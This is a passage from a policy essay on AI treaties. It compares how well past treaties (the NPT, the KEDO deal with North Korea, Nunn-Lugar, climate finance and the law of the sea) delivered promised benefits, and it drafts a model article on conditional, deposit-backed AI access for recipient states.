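1. For the first three years, parties other than recipients shall pay the fund $1 billion a year in total, divided by the UN scale. No party shall pay more than 22%.
2. The fund shall meet each recipient's agreed costs of compliance and inspection. It shall also pay an allowance for access, computing power and training, based on population and income.
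3. A board of seven contributors and seven recipients shall decide by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group.
4. If the parties have not agreed on a new budget when the old one ends, the last yearly amount shall continue, adjusted for inflation.
5. A contributor that is more than a year behind shall collect what it owes through a levy on AI providers in its territory.

The fourth paragraph would let donors reduce the budget only with the recipients' consent, which protects recipients from a cut like the one agreed in Kigali. Donors would probably ask for a smaller first budget in return. The fifth paragraph would fail if a government that refused to pay could also refuse to pass the levy. Each contributor should therefore have to enact the levy before it joins, and the levy's start date should depend only on the size of the contributor's debt.

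## Whether past treaties delivered what they promised

A government weighing an AI treaty has reason to study whether earlier promises of benefits were kept. Richer states have offered reactors, fuel, training, money and mining technology to countries that accepted limits or joined a common regime. Some of these arrived almost in full, others came late, and a few never came.

### Nuclear technical cooperation

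Article IV of the NPT promises help with peaceful nuclear technology but doesn't specify an amount or a date. Much of the organised help comes through the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, which supports work in health, farming and nuclear skills. Each year the agency's members agree on a target for the fund and a suggested share for each state, but payment is voluntary. The figures below, in millions of euros, come from the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025).

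| Year | Target | Paid | Share of target paid | Extra donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 94.1% | 11.9 |
| 2016 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 93.5% | 18.7 |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.4 | 92.4% | 44.1 |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 95.0% | 34.1 |

For a voluntary fund this is a very good record, but it depends on a few large contributors. In 2024, the United States and China, whose shares make up 40% of the target, each paid 98.6% of their share, while 50 of the 177 members paid nothing. Spain, whose share was almost €2 million, pledged €470,000 and paid none of it that year.

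The percentages look high partly because the payers help to set the target. The target has risen by 14% since 2016, about half as fast as prices in the euro area. Extra donations have made up the difference, but they vary a lot from year to year. The programme helped 151 countries and territories in 2024, according to the IAEA, so its total resources of €135 million averaged about €900,000 each. That is roughly a twentieth of the estimated cost of the AI package in the previous section.

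Recipients have complained about the sums for years. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, did so again at the NPT's review conference in May 2026. Its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) calls for a higher target, partly to pay for unfunded projects. It objects at greater length to "undue restrictions" on nuclear exports to developing countries. Access to technology seems to matter to these governments at least as much as aid. An AI treaty that left national controls on chip exports in place would probably provoke the same complaint.

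The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. A dispute over Iran defeated the last attempts at agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Technical cooperation was not the cause. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that Russia blocked the 2022 conference and that the United States was among those that blocked the one in 2015.

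### Two reactors for North Korea

The *Agreed Framework* (1994) between the United States and North Korea was much more exact. North Korea would freeze its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium for bombs, within one month and later dismantle them. The United States would arrange for light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a "target date of 2003". Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would also get heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year.

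The United States agreed to organise the supply but not to pay for all of it. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use the full powers of the presidency to provide the reactors and the oil if the main arrangements failed. But both promises were "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress", and less than three weeks later the Republicans, most of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress from Clinton's party.

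The United States, South Korea and Japan set up an international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to share the cost of reactors for North Korea (Aoki, 2017, *KEDO*). South Korea offered 70% of the estimated $4.6 billion and Japan about $1 billion, leaving roughly $400 million unfunded. North Korea was formally required to repay the cost over 20 years without interest, though some members doubted that it would.

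Work on North Korea's two reactors went slowly. By April 1997 South Korea and Japan had contributed about $38 million, half of it as collateral for oil purchases, according to *U.S./North Korean Agreement* (1997), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) signed the main construction contract in December 1999 and poured the first concrete in August 2002. In late 2003, the year both reactors were due, the project was only about 30% finished, PBS (2003) reported. KEDO ended the project in 2006 after spending $1.56 billion, of which South Korea had paid $1.13 billion, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*.

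The reactors might have been useless even if they had been finished. Aoki notes that North Korea's grid could not have carried the output of even one, and that no KEDO member wanted to pay the more than $1 billion needed to upgrade the grid.

The oil deliveries came closer to what was promised. By November 2001 KEDO had delivered 2.91 million tons. Seven years at the full rate would have been 3.5 million, but the agreement allowed deliveries to build up gradually. Shipments were often late because the administration had told Congress to expect a yearly cost of $20 million to $30 million, far below the real figure. At one point KEDO was $47 million in debt, and North Korea responded to the delays by starting maintenance on its plutonium separation plant, according to US *Senate Hearing 105-652*. Congress cut the oil funding in 1998 after a North Korean missile test, but soon restored it with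 conditions on missiles, which the 1994 agreement did not mention.

The freeze held for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and KEDO stopped the oil that December. North Korea expelled the inspectors the same month and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. PBS reported that it cited the unfinished reactors as its reason for resuming weapons work, while its withdrawal statement blamed hostile American policy. A government that was already enriching in secret might have left even if the reactors had come on time. But the delay gave it an excuse, and perhaps a reason to keep uranium enrichment as a second way to build a bomb.

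### American money for dismantling Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 1991 the US Congress created a programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help these states secure and dismantle the weapons. Congress set no funding total in advance. It provided $300 million to $400 million a year in defence funds from 1992 to 1998 and more after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003). The Obama administration requested around $880 million for this and related programmes for 2013, according to the Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

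The promise to Ukraine was more specific. The United States committed $175 million, but the US Department of Defense told Nunn in a letter that all but about $25 million depended on Ukraine bringing into force an agreement signed in October 1993. Recipients got equipment and services, not cash.

Kazakhstan had no nuclear weapons left by April 1995, Ukraine by June 1996 and Belarus by November 1996, according to *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, an account by DTRA, the American defence agency that ran the work. The account credits the programme with deactivating more than 7,500 warheads. Some of those would have been deactivated without the programme. In its 1994 report *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, GAO judged that the aid appeared crucial for Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but that Russia could meet its arms-reduction obligations without it.

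The auditors also had to check the Pentagon's yearly account of what it had delivered. This gave Congress an outside check, though it sometimes came late. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997) records that the report due in January 1997 came out in late June.

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine had received the equipment, but the memorandum had no way to enforce the assurance that mattered most to Ukraine's safety, which should worry any state that joins an AI treaty mainly for security.

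### The $100 billion climate pledge

In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries, and later extended the promise to 2025. The $100 billion includes private investment that public money helps attract. The table gives yearly totals in billions of dollars. The official figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the estimates of real value come from the charity Oxfam.

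| Year | Official total | Oxfam's estimate of real value |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 | |
| 2021 | 89.6 | |
| 2022 | 115.9 | 28 to 35 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | 31 to 42.5 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 32.5 to 44.5 |

By the official count, donors met the goal two years late. They fell short by a total of about $27 billion in 2020 and 2021, then exceeded the goal by a total of $85 billion over the next three years. The OECD has produced this count since 2015 at the donors' request. Figures for 2025, the last year of the pledge, will not be available before 2027.

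According to *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), the columns differ because the parties never agreed on what counts and because donors usually report a loan at its full value, even though the recipient must repay it. Suppose a donor lends $100 million for ten years at 2% interest when the market rate is 5%. The recipient saves $3 million a year, which is worth about $23 million today, but the official total rises by $100 million. At the market rate, the recipient would save nothing, and the total would still rise by the same amount. In 2024, loans made up 65% of the public money, according to Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*.

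Oxfam campaigns for more aid, and its figures depend on judgements, such as counting at most half the funding for many projects in which climate is a secondary aim. Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official figures follow the donors' own agreed method, but that method is the problem, and an AI treaty could repeat it. A provider that gives hosted access worth $9 million at list prices spends much less than that, so donors and recipients could each report an honest total and still disagree about whether the promise had been kept.

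No developing country left the Paris Agreement when donors missed the goal, but the shortfall soured later talks. In 2024 the parties agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Kowalzig and colleagues point out that the decision doesn't specify how much of that sum developed countries must provide.

### Assistance under the chemical and biological weapons conventions

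The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention repeats the NPT's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" for peaceful purposes and likewise specifies no sum, date or supplier. Only a small support office serves the convention. In 2025, fifty years after it took effect, its parties were still negotiating a mechanism for cooperation. The convention also promises help to a party if the UN Security Council decides that a violation has endangered that party, but no party has invoked that article.

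The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar promise of exchange and a more definite promise of protection. Each party must choose at least one way to help others against chemical attack. It can pay into a voluntary fund, agree with the convention's agency to supply help on demand, or declare within 180 days what help it might give. The agency trains chemists and emergency workers, and in 2023 it opened a laboratory and training centre near The Hague, built with voluntary contributions.

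Nobody can calculate what share of these promises has been fulfilled, because neither convention sets the amount that parties owe. Developing countries regularly ask for more, but each convention still has nearly 190 parties or more.

### Technology transfer under the law of the sea

The strongest duty to share technology in any of these treaties never took effect. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company contracted to mine the deep seabed would have had to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise, an international mining body that the convention created. The duty would have applied only if the Enterprise could not get the technology on the open market, and the company could have charged a fair commercial price. Some developing countries that wanted to mine could have claimed the technology on the same terms. The duty would have ended ten years after the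 Enterprise began commercial production.

The Reagan administration refused to sign the convention, partly because of this clause, and most other industrial states also stayed out. In July 1994, four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted an agreement that cancelled the duty. The Enterprise now has to buy technology on the market or obtain it through joint ventures. If that fails, the seabed authority can only ask companies and their governments to cooperate.

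Germany joined in 1994, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The United States still has not joined. Developing countries had given up their best clause to bring in states that could pay for the system and mine the seabed. They lost little in practice, since no company had begun commercial mining there by 2025. The sample access clause given earlier runs the same risk of being given up, because it too would oblige a few countries' companies to supply what they would prefer to control.

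### Which features go with delivery

| Promise | Amount fixed | Payer named | Deadline | Independent count | Remedy | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technical cooperation | Only a yearly target | Suggested shares | Yearly | IAEA accounts | None | 92% to 99% of the target |
| North Korea, oil | 500,000 tons a year | United States to arrange | Yearly schedule | US auditors | Back-up if Congress agreed | Most of it, often late |
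| North Korea, reactors | About 2,000 megawatts | United States to arrange | 2003 | US auditors | Back-up if Congress agreed | No reactor |
| Soviet weapons | Set yearly by Congress | United States | Yearly budgets | US auditors | None | Several billion dollars of help |
| Climate | $100 billion a year | Developed countries jointly | 2020 | OECD, for the donors | None | Officially in full from 2022 |
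| Chemical weapons, exchange | No | No | No | No | No specific one | Training and a laboratory |
| Biological weapons, exchange | No | No | No | No | No specific one | Little that anyone can measure |
| Seabed technology | Technology used by the miner | Each contractor | On request | Arbitrators in a dispute | Penalties under the contract | Nothing; cancelled in 1994 |

The reactors and the climate pledge each had a fixed amount and a date, but these did not secure delivery. The climate pledge did not set a share for each donor, so any government could blame the others for the shortfall. Promises had better records when payers met them in yearly instalments through an agency with its own budget. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund works this way and also has fixed shares.

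The two promises to North Korea are the most useful comparison because they came from the same agreement and went through the same organisation. Each shipment of oil was useful as soon as it arrived. The reactors needed about a decade of payments before they could produce any electricity, and the governments that had promised them changed in the meantime. Hosted access to AI resembles the oil, while a joint laboratory is closer to the reactors if it must buy chips, hire staff and train a model before members get anything.

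Eight promises are too few to establish a rule. If each of five features were present or absent at random, with equal probability, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of them matched the outcome in six or more of the eight cases. The cases are also not independent, since two come from one agreement, and deciding what counts as "delivered" requires judgement. They show that some designs can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

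### Whether payers kept the promises that suited them

A treaty's wording may have mattered less than whether the paying states benefited. Nunn–Lugar fits this explanation best. Congress kept funding it for two decades without any treaty obligation, because Americans were afraid of unsecured Soviet warheads. The seabed clause fits too, since the industrial states stood to lose by it and refused to accept it.

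Donors' own interests may have influenced how they delivered the climate finance they promised. Cutting emissions in another country also helps the donor, while adaptation, such as building flood defences, mainly helps the recipient. Adaptation received a quarter of the total in 2023 and 2024, down from a third in 2020, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Low-income countries, which emit little, got $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7%. eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* reports that public finance fell by 2.6% in 2024, while private finance, which investors provide for a return, rose by 33%. Emission-cutting projects such as solar farms also earn revenue and can repay loans, which may also help explain adaptation's smaller share.

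North Korea is harder to explain this way. The United States, South Korea and Japan all gained from the plutonium freeze, yet they fell behind on both promises. One reason is that North Korea froze its program within a month, while the reactors were not due for nine years, so the three governments already had much of what they wanted. Another is that many members of Congress thought the agreement was a bad deal, whatever the administration believed. Promises like these need lasting support from the legislators who approve the funding, including after a change of government.

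The payer's interest seems to explain more of this record than the wording does, but the wording had some effect. The climate pledge included a number, so everyone could see that donors had missed it. The OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024) reports that the total then rose by $26.3 billion in 2022, the largest yearly increase so far. Public pressure may have contributed to that rise. The Biological Weapons Convention's "fullest possible exchange" had no number attached, so nobody could apply similar pressure over it.

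This suggests that payers under an AI treaty would deliver most reliably to states whose restraint makes the payers safer. A middle power with a promising AI programme is somewhat like Ukraine in 1993. A state with no AI developers has nothing to dismantle, so a payer would lose little security by stopping its yearly payments. Such a state needs the firmest wording because it has the least bargaining power. Payers would probably also rather supply hosted access, which can win customers for their companies, than train engineers who might later compete with them.

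### Whether disappointed states left

Very few states have left a treaty because it failed to deliver promised benefits. The NPT has 191 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Palestine joined as recently as 2015, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Iran was still a party at the 2026 conference, even though the IAEA had suspended some technical cooperation with it. No recipient has left the chemical or biological weapons conventions over missing assistance, and developing countries stayed in the law of the sea convention after the duty to transfer technology to them was dropped. The United States, which has left the Paris Agreement twice, was a provider of funding under it, not a recipient.

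These inducements probably mattered less than drafters tend to assume. A non-nuclear state gets about €900,000 a year in technical cooperation, and few governments would decide whether to build a bomb on that basis. Pakistan never joined the NPT but can receive the same help as a member of the IAEA, so this help cannot be what keeps other countries in the treaty. They have better reasons to stay, including their neighbours' restraint and the suspicion that leaving would arouse.

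However, staying is weak evidence about why a state joined. Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties offering assistance had many more ratifications, so a promise of aid may help win signatures even if the donor later neglects it. Access to nuclear trade may also keep states in the NPT where aid would not, since leaving would put their fuel supply at risk. A dissatisfied party can also stay but resist new duties. Brazil and Egypt have long refused the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, though disarmament and Israel's arsenal seem to matter more to them than technical aid.

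Many of these states also gave up little by staying. Most parties to the NPT had no plan to build a bomb, and the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. Under an AI treaty, any state that wanted to train large models would give up more, and the sacrifice would grow as AI became more valuable. Governments would also remember how much past treaties had delivered. In the earlier worked example, the state with no developers gained 4 by joining when the parties refused to supply outsiders. If it expected only a third of the promised 6 to arrive, close to Oxfam's upper estimate for the climate money, its gain would fall to zero.

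## Tying benefits to compliance and restraint to delivery

A treaty can make each side's promise depend on the other's. It can withdraw benefits from a party that breaks the limits on AI, and it can excuse a party from some of its duties if the promised benefits never arrive. The choice between these two forms of conditionality matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a state excused from restraint could do irreversible harm.

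### Losing benefits after a breach

The IAEA statute has a procedure for withdrawing help. Inspectors report a breach to the director-general, who passes the report to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The board must tell the state to correct the breach immediately, and must inform all members and the United Nations. If the state does not comply "within a reasonable time", the board may suspend assistance and ask for equipment and materials back. If a member persistently violates the rules, the agency's General Conference can suspend its membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

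The warning gives an honest government time to correct a mistake. But the statute does not define a reasonable time, and the board may decide to do nothing. The board has also had little practice. VCDNP (2022), a report on safeguards, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not cut its technical aid until March 2007, after the Security Council had demanded the cut. The Council allowed aid only for food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, or for light-water reactors. According to the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007), staff sorted the 55 projects open to Iran as follows.

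| Decision | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 33 | Cancer treatment; tests for foot-and-mouth disease; safety at the Bushehr power reactor |
| Screen each activity | 12 | General training in nuclear science; maintenance of nuclear instruments |
| Stop | 10 | Planning for future nuclear power; a nuclear technology centre |

The board approved the cuts by consensus, although the Non-Aligned Movement had opposed them and the United States and France had wanted deeper ones, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA cuts Iran technical aid*. DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) reports that Iran said the cuts would not affect its uranium enrichment, and it went on enriching. The cuts gave Iran little reason to stop, because the agency's aid is worth less than €1 million a year to the average recipient. Enrichment apparently stopped in 2025 because of damage from Israeli and American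 strikes, according to Arms Control Today's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Losing a hosted AI model that runs clinics and tax offices would hurt a government much more than losing the agency's aid.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a more automatic penalty. If a participant complained, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no veto could protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Iran responded by suspending an arrangement made earlier that month to resume cooperation with inspectors, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. An AI treaty should therefore require inspections to continue while benefits are suspended. It should also withdraw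 benefits in stages, so that a state still has something to lose by expelling the inspectors.

### Excusing duties when benefits do not arrive

Under Article 4(7) of the United Nations climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their promises on money and technology. This could be read as a prediction that developing countries cannot act without help, or as permission not to act if help does not come. The article does not specify how large a shortfall in support must be or who decides whether there is one.

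In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the climate convention and the Paris Agreement place obligations on all parties, though these may differ with a country's means. The court also found that developed countries must provide enough finance for the Paris Agreement to achieve its aims (Bansard, *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*). Developing countries can use that finding to argue for more money, but it doesn't specify an amount.

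Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that has taken "all practicable steps" but cannot meet a target because money or technology fell short can notify the secretariat in writing (UNEP, *Article 5*). The country cannot excuse itself, but nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have considered the case at their next meeting. They decide what to do by the same double majority of donors and recipients that governs the ozone fund.

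A drafter could copy this procedure for an AI treaty's lesser duties, such as registering small clusters of chips. The climate convention offers an even simpler model for these duties, in which a developing country's deadline for its first report can run from the day money becomes available.

### The timing problem

Under Miotti's compute-cap treaty, parties must prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP as soon as the treaty binds them. The treaty leaves the verification agency and the benefit-sharing measures to later negotiations. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise gives parties 120 days to move their large clusters into monitored sites, while help with capacity building depends on donations.

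A recipient therefore has reason to fear that it will give up its AI programme and receive nothing. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical because donors have often missed their aid targets and no court can readily enforce an international promise. Suppliers, in turn, fear that a recipient will take the benefits and secretly train a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may refuse to limit their AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because they could end up at a strategic disadvantage.

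Drafters can reduce these fears in three ways.

| Method | Whom it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phased exchange | Both sides, since each risks only one step at a time | A ban on dangerous training cannot be phased in safely |
| Deposit with a third party | The recipient, because the money already exists | Nobody can deposit a model that does not exist yet |
| Entry into force only after payment | The recipient, because it owes nothing until then | One late payer can delay everyone's restraint |

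In a phased exchange, each side delivers a little and waits for the other. Suppose a middle power agrees to hand over clusters worth $10 billion in return for $12 billion of access and computing time. If it hands over everything first, it risks $10 billion. If the exchange has ten equal steps and the middle power moves first in each, it never risks more than $1 billion. The supplier of access and computing time could still cheat at the last step, when it has nothing more to gain from cooperating, but benefits that continue every year avoid this problem because they have no last step.

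Phasing works for handing over chips and accepting inspections, which a state can do gradually, but not for the ban itself. It also works badly if one side's benefit would take years to build, like the reactors promised to North Korea.

A deposit puts the benefit beyond the supplier's control before the recipient gives anything up. The IAEA statute provides for deposits by the side accepting restraint. The agency can require states to deposit surplus plutonium and similar material from agency projects, and must return it promptly when they need it for permitted uses. A treaty body could store surplus AI chips on the same terms, but the chips would lose most of their value within a few years. Money is easier to hold, and a trustee such as a development bank should release it on fixed dates unless somebody proves a breach. If each payment needed a vote, suppliers could withhold the money by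 refusing to agree.

Conditions for entry into force can keep a treaty from starting without the states that have to deliver its benefits. The IAEA statute needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States and China, and also require that its benefit fund be full before it takes effect. But AI training would continue without limits until then, and the last donor to pay could demand concessions. It would be safer to make each supplier pay its share when it ratifies, and let the treaty start even if the fund is not yet full.

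### When a supplier can switch off a state's AI

Conditional benefits give suppliers power over recipients, and this power grows as recipients rely more on the service. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways to abuse that power. A frontier state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it could supply AI on good terms, wait until a country's public services depend on it, then threaten to withdraw it unless the country changes an unrelated policy.

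This objection is serious, because suspending a benefit is an effective penalty when losing it is painful. The IAEA statute, as published in the United Nations treaty collection, forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its help if they are incompatible with the statute. An AI treaty needs the same rule, but the rule has to bind supplier states as well as the treaty body.

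Having several suppliers helps only if they are in different countries. In June 2026, a recipient with contracts with three American companies would still have depended on one government's export decisions. Wiaterek and Snoeij want access to AI that does not rely too heavily on either the United States or China, which suggests adding a third supplier from a middle power such as France. But a recipient that breaks the treaty could also turn to another supplier, so a justified suspension has to bind every supplier.

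Notice periods give a country time to change providers. Suppose a government needs four months to move its services to another model and loses $5 million for each month without AI. A sudden cut-off would cost it $20 million, but three months' notice would reduce the loss to $5 million. If hospitals and other essential services, which account for 60% of the loss, also stayed connected, the loss would fall to $2 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that modest protections could remove most of a supplier's leverage. The same protections would also remove most of the penalty for a real breach, so a treaty should allow longer and wider suspensions for grave breaches.

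If someone is using a supplier's model to attack a power grid, the supplier should be able to act against that account immediately, without giving three months' notice. That right should not extend to the rest of the country's service.

A neutral body could decide whether a longer suspension is justified, but neutrality is hard to achieve. Iran's government no longer trusts the IAEA's independence, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025), partly because it thinks the agency criticised Israeli attacks on nuclear sites less strongly than Russian ones. The agency says it condemned both equally. Its board consists of governments. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that in November 2025 they voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that Iran comply fully with inspections. A small panel chosen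 equally by suppliers and recipients would probably be more credible, though a government that lost a case might still reject the decision.

Guaranteed minimum service is the reply with the best precedent, since Iran kept 33 of its 55 projects. But those projects had separate budgets and purposes. A general-purpose model is more like the twelve mixed projects, because the same account can help a doctor or a weapons engineer. The treaty would need separate, monitored accounts for essential services, and might need to limit those accounts to a less capable model during a suspension.

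### Why restraint should not be the remedy

The ozone treaty can tolerate a delay that would be too dangerous under a ban on AI training, because an escape to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", as Scher and colleagues write.

Suppose a state does not receive its benefit package, estimated earlier to cost $19.5 million a year, and responds by allowing a training run above the threshold. If the run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the $20 trillion catastrophe assumed earlier, the expected harm is $200 million. This is about ten times the value of the package the state was owed, and much of the harm would fall on countries that had paid in full.

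The threat also gives states unequal leverage. A state with no developers could not use the permission to train a frontier model, so suppliers would have little to fear from missing a payment to it. A middle power could use the permission, but might also welcome a late payment as an excuse to train one. The same problem arises if parties respond to any breach by giving up their own duties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that can prove how they are used, considers an agreement in which states would probably retaliate by ceasing to comply themselves, and acknowledges that this would be more dangerous for everyone.

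Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can suspend its duties in some cases after another party's serious breach. A treaty's own rules take precedence over this article, so the drafter of an AI treaty can exclude the remedy, but has to do so expressly, by specifying that a failure to deliver benefits never releases a party from the training ban. The treaty's enforcement articles have to address a rival's secret training run separately.

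Recipients then need other remedies. A trustee can pay for a replacement service from the defaulting supplier's deposit, and the recipient can postpone its own reports and contributions. A supplier that stays in default could lose its vote.

A much stronger option would restrict the supplier's own AI. Finke discusses agreements in which signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding a key. A treaty could let members use these keys to shut down part of a defaulting supplier's computing capacity until it delivered, which would add restraint instead of removing it. A frontier state would be very unlikely to accept this penalty for failing to fund a training budget, and other members could use the keys for coercion. The penalty seems reasonable only for a long and deliberate default.

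### A redraft of Article VII

Miotti's Article VII requires parties only to collaborate on unspecified measures. The version below is meant to answer all seven questions of the concreteness test. It is the author's illustration, and no government has proposed it.

**Model Article VII (author's illustration)**

1. The supplier parties in Annex A shall provide each recipient party in Annex B with hosted access to vetted AI models that Article II permits, and with training in using and testing them. Each recipient may choose among providers from at least two supplier parties.
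2. Each recipient shall receive access and training worth $10 million a year plus $0.20 per inhabitant, up to $30 million in total. Annex A sets each supplier's share of the cost.
3. Each supplier shall pay its share for the first two years to a trustee when it ratifies this treaty, and shall restore the deposit to that level every year. Service shall begin within 90 days of the treaty's entry into force.
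4. A recipient shall receive these benefits while it complies with Articles II and V. A panel of two members chosen by suppliers, two chosen by recipients and a chair chosen by those four may suspend the benefits if it finds a breach that the recipient has not corrected within 60 days. Inspections shall continue, and so shall medical, food, safety and emergency services.
5. A supplier may immediately block an account that poses a serious danger. It shall give the panel its reasons within three days, and the panel shall confirm or lift the block within 14 days. No supplier may otherwise interrupt service or attach conditions to it.
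6. If a supplier fails to deliver for 30 days, the trustee shall buy equivalent service from that supplier's deposit. The recipient may postpone its reports and contributions until delivery resumes. No failure under this article releases any party from Article II.

The references to other articles follow Miotti's treaty, in which Article II bans the largest systems and Article V covers hardware reporting and checks. That treaty only commits its parties to negotiate about an agency, so the redraft creates its own panel and trustee.

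| Question | Reason for the choice | Likely objection from a frontier state |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Fixed shares stop suppliers from blaming each other for a shortfall | It would answer for companies it does not own |
| What | Hosted access arrives quickly, the provider keeps the weights, and training makes the service usable | A rival's companies could win the customers |
| How much | Larger countries get more, and the cap limits the total | Recipients might waste an allowance they did not have to request |
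| By when | The deposit exists before recipients accept restraint | Its legislature would have to pay before it saw any results |
| To whom | Only listed parties benefit, so joining has a value | The list might include its adversaries |
| Condition | The grounds for suspension concern AI and nothing else | A foreign panel could overrule its export controls |
| Remedy | The recipient gets its service without relaxing the training ban | Automatic payments would bypass its yearly budget |

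The panel could borrow its procedure from the ozone treaty's non-compliance rules, set out in UNEP's *Annex IV*. Under those rules, a complaint must be in writing with supporting information, and the secretariat must send a copy to the accused party within two weeks.

For 50 recipients with 20 million inhabitants each, the package would cost $700 million a year and the deposit would be $1.4 billion. A supplier with a 22% share would pay $308 million on ratification. The sum would probably matter less to a frontier state than the fifth paragraph, which takes away its freedom to cut off foreign customers for its own reasons. An American administration that wanted to repeat the order of June 2026 would have to convince the panel within 17 days.

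The redraft cannot fix one weakness in the original treaty. Article II bans even the use of systems above the cap, so a country that stayed out could keep running a downloaded model larger than any that recipients would get. Better training methods have made small models much more useful since 2023, but some governments would still prefer the larger downloaded model.

If a frontier state demanded concessions, a drafter could reduce the allowance or lengthen the 14-day review before giving up the deposit. A recipient can plan around a smaller benefit, but without the deposit it would again have to accept restraint first and hope to be paid later.
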